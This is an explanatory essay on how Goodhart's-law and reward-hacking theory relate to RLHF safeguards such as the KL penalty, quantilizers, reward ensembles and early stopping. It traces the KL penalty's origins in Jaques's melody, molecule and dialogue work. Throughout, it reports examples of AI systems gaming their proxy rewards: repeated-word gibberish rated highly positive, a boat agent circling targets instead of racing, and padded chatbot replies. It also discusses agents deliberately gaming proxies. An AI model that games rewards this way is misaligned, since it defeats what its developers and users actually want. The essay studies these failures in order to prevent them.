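# The influence of Goodhart and hackability theory on RLHF design choices

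## Which training choices are in question, and what would count as influence?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score, then trains the model to score well. The method became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers of chat models still use it, now as one of several training stages.

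The score, or proxy reward, stands in for what people want, the true reward. Training a model hard enough on the proxy can make its answers worse by the true standard, so developers build safeguards into the training. Theorists have also proved results about when optimizing a proxy damages the goal. A central term in that work is *hackable*. A proxy is hackable if some change in the model's behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Whether the safeguards came from this theoretical work is a historical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as theory and what counts as a sign of influence.

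### From human comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can continue text. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good responses written by people. They usually keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the *reference model*, and measure later changes against it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write the examples and do the later labelling. Their model, InstructGPT, was the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

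The next step is to collect comparisons. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better, gathering about 65,000 judgements. Even careful judgements are noisy. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

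From these comparisons the developers train a *reward model*, typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. The usual recipe, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

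P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The last stage is optimization. The language model being trained is now called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This loop can run over tens of thousands of prompts because no human looks at the individual responses. The method works well. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

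The weak point is the reward model, which has learned from a small, narrow sample of text. Stiennon and colleagues found that theirs was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training against such a score rewards padding. They also optimized policies against an earlier reward model to varying degrees. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, human approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

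Researchers call it *overoptimization* when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting in a 2026 lecture, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score measures the wrong thing.

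### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Most of the safeguards need a measure of how much optimization has taken place. The standard one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each of them half the time. After training, the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. For each response, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, weight that by the new probability, and add up:

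0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

A *nat* is the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms. An unchanged policy would score 0, and one that always answered A would score ln 2, or about 0.69. If the reference model had instead answered A just 1% of the time, the same 90/10 policy would have a divergence of about 3.8 nats. The divergence gets large when the policy favours text that the reference model rarely produced, and the reward model has probably seldom seen that sort of text either.

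Practitioners often say "KL distance", but KL divergence is not a true distance because it can change when the two distributions are swapped. In the first example, swapping them changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51. Real prompts have too many possible responses to list, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log ratio.

Reinforcement learning is not the only way to optimize against a reward model. In *best-of-n sampling*, the developer draws n responses from an unchanged model, scores them all and keeps the highest. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post from April 2022, gives the divergence that this produces as

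KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64, and 10 for n = 60,000. (The formula assumes that the same response practically never turns up twice. With only the two responses above, best-of-2 moves the distribution by 0.13 nats where the formula gives 0.19.) The logarithm makes large amounts of optimization very expensive by this route. For small amounts best-of-n can be hard to beat: in WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, best-of-64 did better than the version trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers also like it because there is just one knob to turn.

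### The four safeguards

The *KL penalty* reduces the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from the reference model. For each response, the policy receives the reward model's score minus a coefficient β, chosen by the developer, times the log ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs close to the kind of text their reward model was trained on, and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. Ouyang and colleagues used it to limit overoptimization. Hugging Face's 2022 beginner's guide, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, warned that without the penalty, optimization can produce gibberish that scores well.

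*Early stopping* means ending the run, or going back to an earlier saved version, once scores on an independent check stop improving. The check may be human ratings or a second reward model not used in training. Stopping early guards against training that, late in a run, raises the training score without improving those independent scores.

A *reward model ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. The aim is to prevent the policy from exploiting the quirks of any single model. An ensemble can do little about errors that all its members share, such as a bias toward longer responses.

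An *optimization budget* is a limit on KL divergence, training steps or n that the developer sets in advance. It is meant to keep the policy out of the region where, in earlier experience, the true reward declined. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and a developer who trusted that figure could set a limit below it. Lambert describes much of RLHF research as the study of how to spend a "KL budget".

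These choices overlap in practice. A large β keeps the policy within a few nats of the reference model even if no one set an explicit budget, and early stopping caps the number of training steps. They are still separate decisions, and each could have its own history.

### What "theory" might mean

"Theory" can mean three different things in the claim that Goodhart theory shaped RLHF, and the claim is much easier to defend for some than for others.

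One is Goodhart's law, a saying that comes from Charles Goodhart's writing on British monetary policy. Early work by Goodhart, an economist and later Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, had suggested a fairly stable relation between the money supply and the wider economy. He then observed, as *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts, that such regularities collapse when a government tries to use them to guide policy. That book and Lambert quote the law from the same 1984 publication in different words. Goodhart called it "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*. The popular form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is not his. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, traces it to a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. McIntyre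 (2000) notes that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability in 1996.

The saying may still be true, but it does not specify which measures fail, how much optimization they can withstand or how bad the failure will be. It could have given a developer a reason to distrust the reward model, but not a value for the KL coefficient β or grounds for choosing an ensemble of reward models over a KL penalty.

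Formal results about proxies, by contrast, start from definitions of the proxy reward, the true reward and the set of available policies, and prove when improving the proxy reward must, or need not, lower the true reward. Some apply directly to a safeguard. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for example, relates the success of a KL penalty to how often the reward model makes extreme errors. A developer could in principle use a result of this kind to decide what to do.

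Mathematics from other fields could also have led to these choices. *KL control* is a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward minus a penalty for deviating from a prior policy, which is almost the same as the KL penalty in RLHF. Statisticians have long combined several noisy estimates to get a steadier one. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded data, has its own reasons for keeping a policy close to what the data cover. Someone could arrive at all four safeguards from these fields without having heard of Goodhart. A paper that adds a KL penalty and cites control theory therefore shows the influence of theory, but it should not be counted as a success for the theory of proxies or as trial and error.

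### Grading the evidence

Papers record what their authors chose to cite, and where. A formal result about proxies can appear in five ways in a paper's treatment of a particular safeguard. These are listed from the strongest evidence of influence to the weakest, except for the fourth, which concerns a different kind of paper.

1. The authors give the result as their reason for the choice. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a rule for early stopping from a formal analysis, so a team that adopted the rule and cited the analysis would be a clear case.
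2. They cite it to name or define the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with the saying: it describes overoptimization as a form of Goodhart's law, then turns to an experiment for its evidence.
3. It turns up only among related work. Ouyang and colleagues mention there a catalogue of language-model failures that includes the gaming of badly specified objectives. A catalogue is not a theorem, but a theorem cited in that position would get this grade.
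4. The result explains the choice after the fact. *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyses the KL penalty as something already in common use.
5. It is absent. Where Stiennon and colleagues introduce their KL term, they state its two purposes and cite an earlier paper on dialogue systems that had used one, with no theorem about proxies.

Citations are only rough evidence of influence, because researchers add references to please reviewers and leave out ideas that everyone around them takes for granted. A stated reason can also be a justification added later for a method that was chosen because it worked in a sweep of experiments. The absence of any mention is probably harder to interpret, since the team may never have encountered the theory, or may equally have absorbed it years before.

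Dates can rule out some claims of influence, because a result cannot have caused a choice made before the result existed. Stiennon and colleagues used a KL term in 2020, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* dates from 2024, so that paper's theorems played no part in their decision to include the term. A theorem that came before a choice could have influenced it, but the dates alone cannot show that it did.

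The test also relies on publication dates, which can mislead because ideas circulate before they are published. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which contains the best-known measurements of overoptimization, appeared in conference proceedings in 2023. But the preprint had been out since October 2022, and an OpenAI blog post had covered some of the same material that April. Gao and colleagues credit the formula for best-of-n to an appendix of the 2020 summarization paper. Schulman and Hilton had also worked on InstructGPT. Conversations between colleagues leave no citations, so a gap of a few months between a result and a design choice proves very little, especially inside one company, while a gap of several years is much more reliable evidence.

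Using a safeguard also involves several decisions. Somebody adopts the KL penalty, somebody else sets β, and a later team keeps the penalty or drops it. A theorem that appeared too late to influence the first decision could still have influenced the others, so each decision needs its own date.

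## What do the formal results say about optimizing a proxy?

Between 2015 and 2022, theorists published five general accounts of what can happen when an agent optimizes a flawed objective. The accounts make quite different assumptions about how the proxy goes wrong, and whether they yield practical advice depends mostly on those assumptions.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative to a maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea, which Taylor presented at a conference workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions its designers have some reason to trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by proxy score and picks at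 random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer.

Picking only from the top tenth makes each action there ten times as likely as before, and never more than that. This gives a bound on hidden harm:

expected cost of a q-quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

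Suppose a person would take some disastrous action once in a million tries. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000 tries, whereas a maximizer takes it every time if that action scores highest. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score.

A follow-up post, *Another view of quantilizers*, connects this to Goodhart's law. In its setup, the proxy is accurate on average over the trusted distribution, but an adversary chooses where the errors fall. Taking the highest-scoring action is then dangerous, because the adversary can put an enormous error on one rare action while barely changing the average error.

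Quantilization is very close to best-of-n sampling, which a commenter on *Explained simply: quantilizers* calls a simpler way to get something almost as good. With n draws, no response can become more than n times as likely as under the original model, so best-of-64 can multiply the expected hidden cost by at most 64. A quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same cap and, by Taylor's optimality result, a proxy score at least as high. The commenter thinks the optimality theorem was the valuable part of the work, since RLHF already has its KL penalty.

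Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the proxy score and a hidden remainder, and shows that the guarantee holds only if the remainder has an upper limit. Suppose half of the trusted actions carry a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The trusted distribution looks harmless because these effects average to zero. If the harmful half also has the better proxy scores, a quantilizer keeps the harmful actions and discards the beneficial ones that offset them. Where hidden effects can only be harmful, and reduce true performance by k on average under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q.

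Carey also tried quantilizers in simulations of three tasks, which were a car on a hill, a hopping robot and video pinball. In all three, they did better than the agent trained to maximize the proxy, but they did clearly better than plain imitation only with the hopping robot. In pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

MIRI listed other weaknesses, including poor behaviour in repeated games, where the caps multiply from round to round. A language model that quantilized each token separately with q = 0.1 could make a particular 20-token reply 10²⁰ times as likely as before. Quantilizing whole replies avoids this. The method also depends heavily on the choice of trusted distribution, which in RLHF would presumably be the reference model.

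### Corrupted reward channels

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied an agent whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states of its environment. Their examples include a boat-racing agent that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race, and an imaginary house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. They measured *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the truth from the start.

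If there is no restriction on the corruption, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any policy could have. This is because every possible world has a mirror image in which all the true rewards are reversed and the corruption is reversed to match, so the agent observes exactly the same thing in both. Whatever it gains in one world, it loses in the other. In the robot example, the robot can't tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

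Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and making high rewards plentiful. An agent that maximized observed reward could still do almost as badly as possible. So could a more sophisticated agent that used observed reward only as evidence about true reward, because it could not tell from its data which states were corrupt.

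They found two solutions. One is to let the agent check a state's reward using information from other states. If at most m states are corrupt, and the agent can learn about each state either from a known safe state or from more than 2m different ones, it can recover the true rewards, by majority vote if necessary. This result doesn't extend to ensembles of reward models that share their errors, because the vote works only when the number of wrong votes has a known limit, and those ensembles have no such limit.

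The other is a quantilizer. If at most m of N states are corrupt, the agent explores, picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least

δ = 1 − √(m/N)

and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the average regret per step is then at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². With one state in a thousand corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret at most about 0.06. The authors justify this partly by Goodhart's law, in what they call a softer reading: reward stays a good measure as long as the agent does not optimize it too hard.

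Random behaviour alone does not help. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt one with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that adds noise to its choice of action ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time. The quantilizer chooses at random between the two states instead of among the actions, so it ends up in the good state half the time.

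They tested the threshold in a grid of 25 tiles, one of them corrupt, where the formula gives δ = 0.8. A standard reinforcement learning agent earned almost no true reward. With four good tiles, the quantilizer averaged 0.77 at a threshold of 0.8, the best result of the three thresholds tried. With one or two good tiles, 0.8 was the worst of the three, and with one it averaged only 0.05, against 0.38 for a threshold of 0.2. Results varied a lot from run to run. The proof also assumes that high-reward states are common, but most tiles in this grid give very little reward. A developer using the formula would have to know whether the environment met that assumption and how many states were corrupt.

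### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant instead sorted the ways a proxy can fail into four categories. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both restate these categories.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. Selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raised the score, so the top-scoring option tends to be worse than its score suggests.

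In *extremal Goodhart*, optimization reaches a range where the earlier correlation between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a reward model may rank ordinary summaries well but give its highest score to text unlike anything in its training data.

*Causal Goodhart* arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Gao and colleagues use it to explain a bias toward length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length itself.

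In *adversarial Goodhart*, an agent games the proxy on purpose. Gao and colleagues did not expect the models they studied in 2022 to do this, and warned that their measurements might not apply to models that could.

These categories call for different responses from a training team. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, using Bayes' theorem, which in practice means discounting high scores. If every response's score is equally noisy, discounting leaves the ranking unchanged, and the top-scoring response is still the best bet. It will be worse than its score suggests, but that alone is no reason to stop optimizing. The extremal kind, however, is a reason to stay near familiar text. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends quantilizers to problems with many steps, presents them as a remedy for this problem.

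The classification does not specify how closely a proxy must match the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant described their categories mathematically, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) argues that they did not fully formalize the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) gave a more precise result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They proved that the outcome of optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of its error, meaning how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Long-tailed errors make the harmful outcome more likely. The result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* also depends on the tail of the error.

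### Proxies that leave something out

Some proxies are accurate about everything they measure but leave out things that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; appeared at a conference in 2020) models this case. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but the robot's proxy covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

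Their illustration is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a true utility of 16. Shifting resources toward revenue and engagement helps at first. If all four attributes reach 5, true utility is 20, the highest possible. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise. At its maximum, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, diversity and well-being are zero, and true utility is about 14.1, lower than at the start.

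Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. In the example the minimum is zero, which limits the damage. They also gave the exact condition under which utility can fall below any given level, provided the missing attributes can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition is that no attribute can become extreme while the person stays reasonably well off. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to make this condition hold. When it fails, the robot can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit without ruining the person.

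How well the theorem's model fits RLHF is debatable. A reward model learns from overall judgements rather than a list of attributes, so nobody decides which attributes to leave out. A property can still be left out in effect if labelers can't check it, such as whether an obscure factual claim is correct. But the theorem also assumes that the optimizer optimizes the proxy completely, and training runs stop long before that.

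The paper argues that its results support limiting an agent's impact on the world and letting people revise the proxy as the agent works. In its model, a person who updates the proxy at regular intervals can gain from the agent even under adversarial assumptions. The nearest equivalent in RLHF is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model, which none of the four safeguards does.

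### Hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe regardless of how the optimizer behaves. Write J₁(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

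A proxy and a true reward are *unhackable* if there is no pair of policies, π and π′, for which moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This definition counts every such pair, whether or not training would ever make that move. Skalse and colleagues chose it because, they argue, nobody can predict well what path a reinforcement learning algorithm will take.

A pair of rewards is unhackable for uninteresting reasons in two cases. In the first, one of the rewards is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value, so changing the policy can't raise it. In the second, the two rewards are *equivalent*, meaning they put all the policies in the same order. The main theorem is that these are the only unhackable pairs over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random).

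This is stronger than it may sound, because ranking the individual responses correctly is not enough. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy and true rewards both rank A above B and B above C. A policy that gives A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time has an expected reward of 0.55 under both. Switching to a policy that always gives B raises the expected proxy reward to 0.60 but lowers the expected true reward to 0.50.

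The proxy slightly overvalues B compared with a gamble between A and C. Under the true reward, B is worth the same as a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C. Under the proxy, it is worth the same as a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The two rewards therefore disagree about whether to swap B for any mix that gives A between 50% and 60% of the time. To avoid such disagreements, the proxy must get the spacing between scores right as well as their order. For a single prompt, it would have to equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, possibly with a constant added. A reward model trained on noisy human choices is unlikely to achieve this over every possible response.

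The example becomes unhackable if the set of policies is finite and contains only always giving A, always giving B and always giving C, because the proxy ranks those three correctly. A cruder proxy that scored A at 1 and both B and C at 0 would also be unhackable, since it ties B and C but never reverses the true order. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in that theorem, which fails if the policies all lie along one line, as when each is a mix of the same two responses. Any non-trivial reward then ranks the policies by how often they give one of the two responses, so two such rewards rank them either identically or in opposite orders.

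A safe proxy may exist but be hard to find. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

The theorem also applies to any smaller set of stochastic policies that has some "volume" in the space of policies, such as the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score. By the same reasoning, it applies to the set of all policies within a small KL divergence of the reference model, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. In the three-response example, we can take any policy that uses all three responses and move one percentage point of probability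 to B, with 0.55 of a point coming from A and 0.45 from C. This raises the proxy by 0.0005 and lowers the true reward by 0.0005. A KL budget can keep such losses small, but the proxy is still hackable under any budget above zero.

By the same arithmetic, a loss of 0.0005 counts as much as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking. They suggest that later work ignore small losses, or weight each bad move by how likely training is to make it. The theorem also does not strictly cover real neural networks, which have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts and so can represent only a small part of the full policy space. I doubt that this limit on the policies helps much in practice, because nothing suggests that it rules out the bad moves.

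### What could a training team set?

Of these results, Taylor's bound comes closest to a practical rule. If a team audits its reference model, finds one seriously harmful reply in 100,000, and will accept one in 1,000, it can use a quantilizer with q = 0.01, or best-of-n with n up to 100, whatever errors the reward model makes. The result was available years before anyone used RLHF to train a chatbot. The audit is the difficult part, because the harms that matter most may be too rare to appear in any sample the team could realistically check.

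Everitt and colleagues also give a numerical threshold, δ, but it depends on the proportion of corrupt states. For a language model, that would be something like the proportion of possible texts that the reward model badly overrates, which nobody knows.

None of the five results gives a value for the KL coefficient β. Taylor's theorem does not carry over to the KL penalty. Quantilizers and the penalty both keep the policy near a trusted distribution, but a quantilizer caps how much more likely *any* response can become. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one rare response becomes much more likely. If the reference model gives some disastrous reply once in a billion times and the policy gives it once in a hundred, that reply has become ten million times as likely, yet the KL divergence can be only about 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can have a divergence of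 up to 4.6 nats, but it never makes any reply more than a hundred times as likely. To get Taylor's guarantee, a team would have to limit the largest ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, which the standard penalty does not do.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model, there is often a best moment to stop optimizing the proxy, but finding it requires the true utility function, and anyone who had that would not need a proxy. They recommend revising the proxy, though not on any particular schedule. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* later provided a stopping rule.

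The four Goodhart categories and the hackability theorem are warnings. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting optimization, but they don't say by how much. They recommend validating a trained policy before deploying it. They also observe that reward hacking had so far usually been avoidable in practice with some care, citing the summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues, which already used a KL penalty.

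## Where did the KL penalty come from?

OpenAI took the KL penalty in its 2020 summarization paper from Natasha Jaques, a researcher at Google Brain and MIT. She and her colleagues had first used it about three years earlier to improve a program that wrote melodies.

### Melodies and molecules

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, had trained a neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. It predicted well and composed badly: 63% of its notes fell in stretches that repeated the same note too often. They wrote a reward based on a textbook of melodic composition, with points for staying in key and repeating motifs and a heavy penalty for repeated notes. But the rules captured only part of what makes a melody pleasant, and training on them could erase what the network had learned from real songs. So they kept a frozen copy of the network and trained a new one to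 maximize

(expected reward) / c − KL(new policy, frozen copy)

where c is a constant they chose. Multiplying through by c gives the objective now used in RLHF, with c in the place of β.

Jaques and colleagues derived the KL penalty from KL control, citing Emanuel Todorov (2007), Hilbert Kappen and colleagues (2012) and Konrad Rawlik and colleagues (2012). Penalizing an agent for departing from a prior policy was standard in that field, but the prior policies carried little information. Rawlik's algorithm used the agent's own policy from the previous step, and another method, G-learning, used a uniformly random policy. Jaques and colleagues introduced the use of a model trained on data as the prior.

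They gave three reasons for it: they wanted to retain what the network had learned from the songs, they wanted varied output, and they distrusted the reward. They wrote that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", citing papers on the evaluation of image captions and dialogue systems. This is the worry behind Goodhart's law, but they cited neither the law nor any formal work on proxies, although Taylor's quantilizers had been public since 2015.

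A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that, judged by the frozen copy, its notes looked like random picks from the 38 available actions. The networks held near the frozen copy almost eliminated the repeated notes, and listeners preferred their melodies to those of the original network. (Nobody asked the listeners about the rules-only version.)

The experiment gives less support to the control theory itself. A KL penalty has two parts. One rewards choices to which the frozen copy assigns high probability, and the other rewards *entropy*, the unpredictability of the policy's choices. Jaques and colleagues also tried using only the first part, which they called the simplest and most naive approach. Listeners liked the resulting melodies about as much as those from the better of the two algorithms derived from KL control. They liked the other derived algorithm's melodies less than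 either, and 29% of its notes were out of key.

The second application was to generate drug-like molecules, written as strings of characters. The researchers saw that the model could exploit the reward, for instance by writing long chains of carbon atoms that scored unrealistically well on one chemical measure. They added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than anything in the training data, but the tuned model still favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The frozen reference model also gave carbon a high probability, which they thought was part of the problem, since a KL penalty does little to discourage a shortcut that the reference model already favours.

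### Learning from recorded conversations

Two years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots for a further reason. The chatbots had to learn from a fixed set of about 14,000 recorded exchanges, without trying anything new on people. The learning algorithm estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring and favours the highest estimate, so it tends to pick words whose estimates are too high by chance. Trying those words on people would reveal the error, but a chatbot limited to old recordings can't do that, and it drifts toward words about which it has almost no data. The penalty counters this by keeping the chatbot close to a pre-trained dialogue model, and so to words that the data cover.

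The reward combined signs that the human was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, long replies and how often they typed "ha". The bot also earned points for asking questions. Without the penalty, a bot learned to ask a question every turn and to pad each reply to the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases like "where did you say to me?". Bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

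The researchers recruited 90 people to chat with the bots and rate them on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. The three versions with the penalty averaged between 14.0 and 14.7, and the three without it between 10.6 and 11.9, a statistically significant difference. One of the versions without the penalty had another protection: it used the lowest of several estimates of future reward. It scored 11.1, so in this experiment using cautious estimates did not work as well as staying near the original model.

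Compared with the pre-trained model, which had no reinforcement learning, the trained bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from people but got no better ratings for quality. The penalty seems to have kept the training from ruining the bots, while the reward did little to improve their conversation. Jaques and colleagues wrote that the true reward in dialogue is unknown, that exploiting the measured one can make conversations worse, and that KL control may be especially necessary for this reason. They again cited no work on Goodhart's law.

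### OpenAI adopts the penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the pieces of modern RLHF together at OpenAI: a large pre-trained language model (a version of GPT-2), a reward model trained on human choices, and a KL penalty. They write that they follow both of Jaques's papers in using it. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy π receives

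R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score and ρ is the reference model.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives several purposes for the KL penalty. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. It was also part of the task definition in the paper's two style tasks, which were to continue a passage of fiction either cheerfully or with vivid description. The labelers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

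To show what happens without the KL penalty, they trained a policy against a classifier that scored whether text sounded like a positive product review. Whatever the prompt, the policy produced lines such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. A second policy, trained with an entropy bonus but no KL penalty, also wrote gibberish. The KL penalty must therefore keep text readable through its other half, which pulls the policy toward text that has high probability under the reference model, rather than through its entropy bonus.

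Ziegler and colleagues also built a controller that adjusts β during training to reach a chosen divergence. At each step it computes

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 10 nats. If the policy has reached 15, the error of 0.5 is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If it is at 9, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. They used the controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They give no theoretical derivation for any of these values.

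The penalty was one of two defences against a reward model losing its accuracy. A reward model trained only on the original model's text may judge badly once the policy writes something different. As the second defence, Ziegler and colleagues collected *online* data in some runs: labelers kept comparing the current policy's outputs during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model as the comparisons accumulated. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the online version to one trained only on the original model's outputs 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 64% according to its results table. On the style tasks, online data made no real difference. The following year, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published a theorem about incomplete proxies that supports revising the proxy as the agent works.

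Neither defence could correct for flaws in the labelers' own judgments. The online summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and described a mismatch between the quality the researchers wanted and the quality labelers assessed. Collecting more labels from the same people would only have strengthened the reward model's preference for copying.

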